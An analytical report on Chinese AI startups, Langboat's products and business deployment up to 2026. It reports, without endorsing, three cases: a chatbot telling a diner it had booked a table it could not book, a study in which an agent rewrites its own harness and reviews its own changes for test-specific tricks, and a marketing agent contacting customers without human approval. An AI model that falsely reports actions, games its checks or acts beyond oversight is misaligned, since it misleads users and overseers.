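Liang Wenfeng made nearly the opposite decision in the spring of 2023. Asked whether DeepSeek would train a model for a field such as finance, he told Yu, "We're going to do AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a human. DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others.

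Liang did not think niche markets were a bad business. Large companies controlled many of them, he said, but the needs of individual customers were fragmented, which suited flexible startups. He also expected applications to become easier to build, so a startup could enter at any point in the next twenty years. Zhou could have agreed with most of this.

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, had grown to more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. It had invested about 1 billion yuan in a computer with some 10,000 A100 processors, a third of the number Qian gave for ChatGPT and about 300 times as many as MOSS had. The venture capital firms Liang approached wanted products and a way to sell their stakes, and had doubts about funding research. Langboat depended on investors of this kind. Zhou's advice therefore described the position of a venture-backed startup quite accurately, but DeepSeek, though also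 new, had resources that such startups lacked.

DeepSeek's results are nevertheless good evidence for what Zhou said about algorithms. The company said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, or some 40 million yuan. That is within the budget Zhou had suggested, and V3 competed with the best American models. The figure excludes the purchase of the processors and the earlier research and experiments, which Liang had called the expensive part.

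Lee offered a wider estimate in a March 2025 Bloomberg interview, which his company published as *彭博社对话李开复* (2025) ("Bloomberg in conversation with Kai-Fu Lee"). He guessed that DeepSeek had operated on 2 per cent of the $7 billion he said OpenAI spent in 2024. That would be $140 million, or about 1 billion yuan, in one year, which is more than Langboat had raised in total by March 2023. Lee also said that having few processors had forced DeepSeek to use them ten times more effectively. He was then promoting a product built on DeepSeek's models, so his numbers are best treated as rough.

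DeepSeek also exposed a weakness in Zhou's warning against trying to surpass OpenAI across the board. It changed the market without surpassing OpenAI, by releasing a model that was nearly as good and that anyone could download for free.

### 01.AI comes round to the business market

Lee had also started with a broad plan, "Project AI 2.0", a proposed global company with its own AI platform and productivity applications. It was the main subject of the *China Daily* article that quoted Zhou. Lee told Cheng that Chinese companies might be less advanced than American ones but would win anyway. The project became 01.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion by May 2024, when Fortune's *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (2024) appeared. 01.AI was then launching a larger model, Yi-Large, and had agreed in March to cooperate with Langboat, so Lee had a stake in both strategies.

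The broad plan lasted less than two years. In January 2025, Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) reported that 01.AI would stop training the largest models and concentrate on faster, cheaper ones that it could sell. Part of its team was joining Alibaba, with which it had set up a laboratory. Lee blamed limited access to chips and difficulty raising money, problems that Zhou or others had named in the spring of 2023.

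On 17 March 2025, 01.AI launched a platform to help businesses use DeepSeek's models. Lv described the platform as a package of software and hardware in *China’s 01.AI Launches Enterprise LLM Platform for DeepSeek Deployment*. Lee compared DeepSeek to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which few people could use by itself. 01.AI would supply the rest, including tools for building applications and connections to a company's databases. A year later, Lee was promoting software agents for businesses.

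01.AI's change of course supports Zhou's doubts about startups that chase the largest models, but it weakens the case for his other advice, that a startup should pay to train its own model. Lee told Bloomberg that foundation models had become a commodity and that investors no longer wanted to fund new ones. If a free model is better than anything a company can train for 40 million yuan, the company may do better to spend the money on adapting the free model. A bank with unusual data or strict rules might still want a supplier that controls its own model, but that is a narrower argument than the one Zhou made in 2023.

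### The startups that kept training large models

Lee's prediction about investors was wrong for at least two companies. In May 2026, DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Moonshot AI, the startup behind the chatbot Kimi, was completing a $2 billion funding round at a valuation above $20 billion. Its total funding came to 37.6 billion yuan, enough to pay for GPT-3's training more than a thousand times. MiniMax, another developer of large models, listed in Hong Kong that January and had a market value of about 228 billion yuan by the end of May.

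Neither company started with a hedge fund's computers, as DeepSeek did, so their success is stronger evidence against Zhou's advice. They show that a Chinese startup could lose money on large models and still, so far, reach a high valuation. A high valuation does not mean that a company makes a profit, and two successes are little evidence of the odds for the dozens of organisations that released models in 2023. Zhou's warning was sound for most startups, but following it would have been costly for the few able to keep raising billions.

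### The gap with the United States in 2026

By March 2026, Chinese models were commonly thought to be six to twelve months behind the best American ones, according to an interviewer who questioned Lee for an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Lee did not dispute the American lead. Zhou's caution about trying to surpass OpenAI, which he had qualified with "for now", therefore still held after three years.

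The gap has fluctuated. In the same interview, Lee estimated it at three months when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. He thought Google's progress with Gemini had since widened it to perhaps twelve months, and that the average was about six. These are one investor's estimates, but the pattern is plausible. Lee argued that most breakthroughs came from the United States, which had leading researchers and far more computing power, and that Chinese engineers could reproduce them quickly once they knew these were possible. They might work from first principles, study how the American model behaved, or train their own model on its output.

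Computing power remains the main constraint. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes how Chinese developers have adapted to limited access to leading processors for training, running and testing models. One response is to connect large numbers of domestic chips. Huawei, for example, designed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD to link up to 8,192 processors into a single system. This approach costs much more than Zhou's use of "very small GPUs".

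Zhou's business advice has become more conventional. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese companies focus on open models, low costs and quick development of applications because they are short of capital and advanced processors and can make less profit at home. Zhou had recommended low costs and quick development of applications in 2023, though the open models have mostly come from companies that did not follow his advice.

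## Reliability, control and business deployment, up to 2026

A model that suits a customer's budget and industry must also get the customer's facts right. Zhou and Zhang addressed this problem in their 2021 slides under the heading "controllable generation", which means generating text that follows a given title, keywords or facts. Langboat hoped to sell it for marketing copy, news summaries, novels and scripts.

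### Checking generated text in 2021

A customer could give Langboat's program a title, keywords and "triples", which are three-part facts such as (frame, weight, very light) for a pair of sunglasses. Langboat made training examples by automatically extracting keywords and triples from existing texts, and trained the model to write a text from them. Other software then scored, filtered and corrected the model's output.

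Zhou and Zhang listed four things to check. Control meant that the text reflected the title, keywords and triples. Consistency meant that it did not contradict itself. One sample text failed this check by saying that a boy called Xiaoming loves surfing and, in the next sentence, that he does not. Conciseness meant avoiding repeated words and sentence patterns, and fluency meant that the sentences read smoothly together.

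A shampoo advertisement shows why control was hard to check. The model was given the title "shampoo", the keywords ginger juice, life, diet and care, and the triple (hair loss, troubles, men). It wrote that hair loss troubled many women, blamed stress, irregular meals and a lack of regular care, and recommended a ginger shampoo. All four keywords appear in the text, so a program that checked only for keywords would have missed that the advertisement was aimed at women instead of men.

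The four checks would miss another weakness in the text, because they compared a text with its instructions and with itself but not with the facts. The customer supplied "diet" only as a keyword, and the model turned it into a claim that irregular meals lead to hair loss.

Langboat's own tests gave these results. Higher is better in every column except perplexity.

| Text | Control | Word overlap with reference | Conciseness | Perplexity |
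|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 100 | 100 | 45.4 | 43.0 |
| Mengzi, trained for control | 86.0 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Mengzi, base model | 82.1 | 37.7 | 35.6 | 27.7 |
| GPT | 56.0 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 26.1 |

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 26 means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among 26 equally likely words. GPT scored slightly better than Mengzi, but the reference text scored worst, so low perplexity is a poor guide to good writing. GPT's text was also about as concise as Mengzi's and almost as close to the reference, and its only large weakness was in following instructions.

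Zhou and Zhang did not explain how Langboat calculated the control score, how many texts it tested or which version of GPT it used. Elsewhere they credited Mengzi's design with better control than "the GPT structure", so the comparison model was probably a left-to-right model of modest size, not GPT-3.

Detailed instructions improved control more than training for controllable generation did. The base model scored 75.0 when given only a title. Adding keywords and triples raised the score by 7.1 points, and the training added another 3.9. Langboat's method therefore worked best when the customer already had the facts and only needed them written up.

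### Answers with sources

With many business questions, by contrast, the employee does not know the facts and wants the software to find them. Langboat sells a knowledge base for this purpose. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question.

Suppose a bank employee asks whether she may accept a gift from a client. According to Langboat's *Enterprise Intelligent Knowledge Base Solution*, the software has already divided the bank's policies into indexed sections. It corrects and rewrites her question, searches in several ways and ranks the results. The model then writes an answer with a link to the source paragraph. It can decline to answer if the information is insufficient or uncertain.

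Langboat advertises the knowledge base as "hallucination-free", which goes too far because the search may find an outdated policy or the model may misread the right one. In its description of the solution, the company more cautiously promises "hallucination control" and says that the model draws on its own knowledge as well as the documents. Anything the model adds from its own knowledge cannot be linked to a source paragraph.

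Beijing's science and technology commission was more sceptical in *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告* ("Industry applications of large AI models in Beijing"), which apparently dates from 2024. It found that retrieval clearly improved answers about finance, but that no method yet removed the root cause of hallucination. Keeping the documents up to date also cost money, and collections tended to fill with duplicate and expired material.

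A later test helps explain why retrieval is still a sensible approach. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, researchers at the University of Hong Kong compared 37 Chinese and American models. In *警惕 AI"信口开河"* ("Beware of AI talking nonsense"), Jiang, Lu and colleagues distinguished statements that contradict the facts from statements that depart from the model's source material or instructions. The models were better at avoiding the second kind of error. Retrieval uses this strength because the model has to stay close to a passage instead of recalling a fact. But the shampoo advertisement was also an error of the second kind, so supplying a source does not guarantee a faithful answer.

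Most of the customers Langboat names have their employees use its software, rather than offering it directly to the public. China Merchants Bank's staff ask it about internal policies and outside regulations. At Z-Bank it suggests answers to customer service agents during calls, and at the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC) it searches internal research. The Beijing commission reported that most buyers in the city limited such software to their own staff because its answers were not accurate enough for outsiders. Langboat does not publish error rates for any of the three systems. The closest it comes to a measured result is a claim on its home page that its translation software made CICC's translators 40 per cent more efficient.

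Langboat's meeting assistant transcribes financial meetings, corrects errors and removes redundant words. This makes a transcript easier to read, but it could also remove signs of a speaker's uncertainty, which investors need to see. For example, "I think" and "perhaps" can look redundant in "profits will, I think, perhaps recover", but without them the forecast would sound certain.

### What "trusted" means for an agent

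Langboat says all its products rest on its Mengzi models and a "trusted-agent technology stack". An agent is a system in which a model plans steps and uses software tools to finish a task. In slides for a Langboat event in March 2025, Guo Yuan described the change to agents as a move from generating content to delivering results. Guo's example was a customer service assistant for financial trust products, made with Langboat's agent builder.

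The company does not define "trusted", so readers have to infer its meaning from each product's features. The table compares the knowledge base with LangClaw, the company's agent system, as Langboat's *LangClaw Enterprise Digital Workforce Platform* describes it.

| Safeguard | Knowledge base | LangClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Yes, to the paragraph | No mention |
| Declining to answer when unsure | Yes | No mention |
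| Access permissions | "Controlled access" at CICC | General promise to control data and actions |
| Audit records | Listed as a customer need | Yes, for the whole process |
| Isolated execution | No mention | Yes, in a virtual "sandbox" |
| Human approval before an action | No mention | No mention |
| Installation on the customer's machines | No mention | No mention |

Langboat has offered on-site installation for its software in general, and its financial customers may well insist on it. In a contest organised by the Beijing commission, Bank of Beijing let competitors use its audit data only on local machines.

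The missing approval step matters more for LangClaw than for the knowledge base, because LangClaw takes actions. Langboat advertises two uses for it. In the first, the agent produces a regular business report by collecting figures from several systems, looking for trends and sending the result to staff. Langboat says this cuts three hours of work to ten minutes. A manager who reads the report may notice a wrong figure. In the second use, marketing, the agent divides customers into groups, plans how to approach them and contacts them. Langboat promises that the agent carries out each strategy as soon as it generates it, "with no manual intervention".

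A sandbox would not prevent a mistake in the second case. It limits the damage a program can do to the machine it runs on, but the agent is allowed to contact customers and could still send them an unsuitable message. The audit record would help the company find out afterwards what went wrong. A company using LangClaw could presumably add an approval step, since it can configure its own workflows, but Langboat does not present one as standard.

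Other Chinese companies already use agents on a large scale. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes a Nanjing factory where the telecommunications company ZTE runs more than 80 agents. They helped cut the distance travelled to collect materials from over 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. However, experts told Xinhua that it was still unclear whether agents in general would bring reliable returns or how they would affect employment.

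Langboat also faces much larger competitors. According to Yicai Global's *China's Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market* (2026), Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are competing for business customers, who pay more than individuals. LangClaw connects to Feishu, DingTalk and WeCom, the workplace platforms of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so Langboat partly depends on its rivals to reach its users. Its best chance is probably to know an industry in detail, as Zhou advised startups to do in 2023.

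### Doing the same task three times

Zhou also co-authored *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which measures how consistently an agent works. The paper studies the "harness", the program around a model that runs its tools, stores its history and decides when a task is finished. The researchers let an agent rewrite parts of its own harness after comparing its successful and failed attempts at the same tasks.

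Each change had to pass three checks, or the system restored the previous version. Software first tested whether the new code was valid. The agent then reviewed the change for tricks that would help only with the practice tasks, and finally the system tried it on two tasks. These checks did not test whether a change would be safe in a company's systems, and the agent reviewed its own changes. However, it could not alter the code that sets up its sandbox.

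The team tested the new harness on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. It raised the average success rate from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from 52 to 58, and the number solved all three times rose from 27 to 32. The improved agent therefore had mixed results on 26 tasks. The 32 tasks it solved every time are the most relevant figure for a business that runs a task once and acts on the result.

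Consistency was also harder to transfer than average performance. When the agent had practised on software repair instead, its success rate on the command-line tasks still rose, to 49.4 per cent, but the number of tasks it solved in all three attempts did not increase.

Zhou is thirteenth of the fifteen authors and the only one from Langboat. Nothing connects the method to LangClaw. His own views on hallucination, data security, regulation, job losses, misuse and loss of control are unclear, because the evidence comes from product descriptions and research he co-authored, not from interviews or speeches.

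### Registration and responsibility

Langboat displays a registration code for Mengzi GPT, Beijing-MengZiGPT-20231205, which appears to combine the city, the model's name and the date, 5 December 2023. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Langboat also lists two other record numbers, which look like algorithm filing numbers.

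The measures do not cover tools that a company uses internally without offering them to the public. Langboat therefore had to register Mengzi GPT to open it to the public, but a bank's private knowledge base may fall outside the requirement. Providers must also take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable, though the measures set no maximum error rate. The registration code shows that Mengzi GPT went through the official procedure, but it does not guarantee that the model's answers are correct.

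Registration also does not settle who is liable for a wrong answer. In May 2026, a chatbot told a diner in Zhenjiang that it had reserved a table, although it had no way to contact the restaurant. Legal Daily (2026) asked two law professors about such cases in *部分用户使用人工智能却被"幻觉"误导* ("Some AI users misled by 'hallucinations'"). Tao Qian argued that Chinese law treats generative AI as a service, not a product, so a provider is liable only if it was at fault. Zhang Linghan said that a provider could not use hallucination as an excuse if it had neglected its duty of care or led users to rely unreasonably on the system.

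Both were discussing services for the public, whereas a bank that buys software from Langboat can settle many of these questions in its contract. But by Zhang Linghan's reasoning, calling a product "hallucination-free" could count against the seller, since it encourages customers to skip the checking that the paragraph links make possible.
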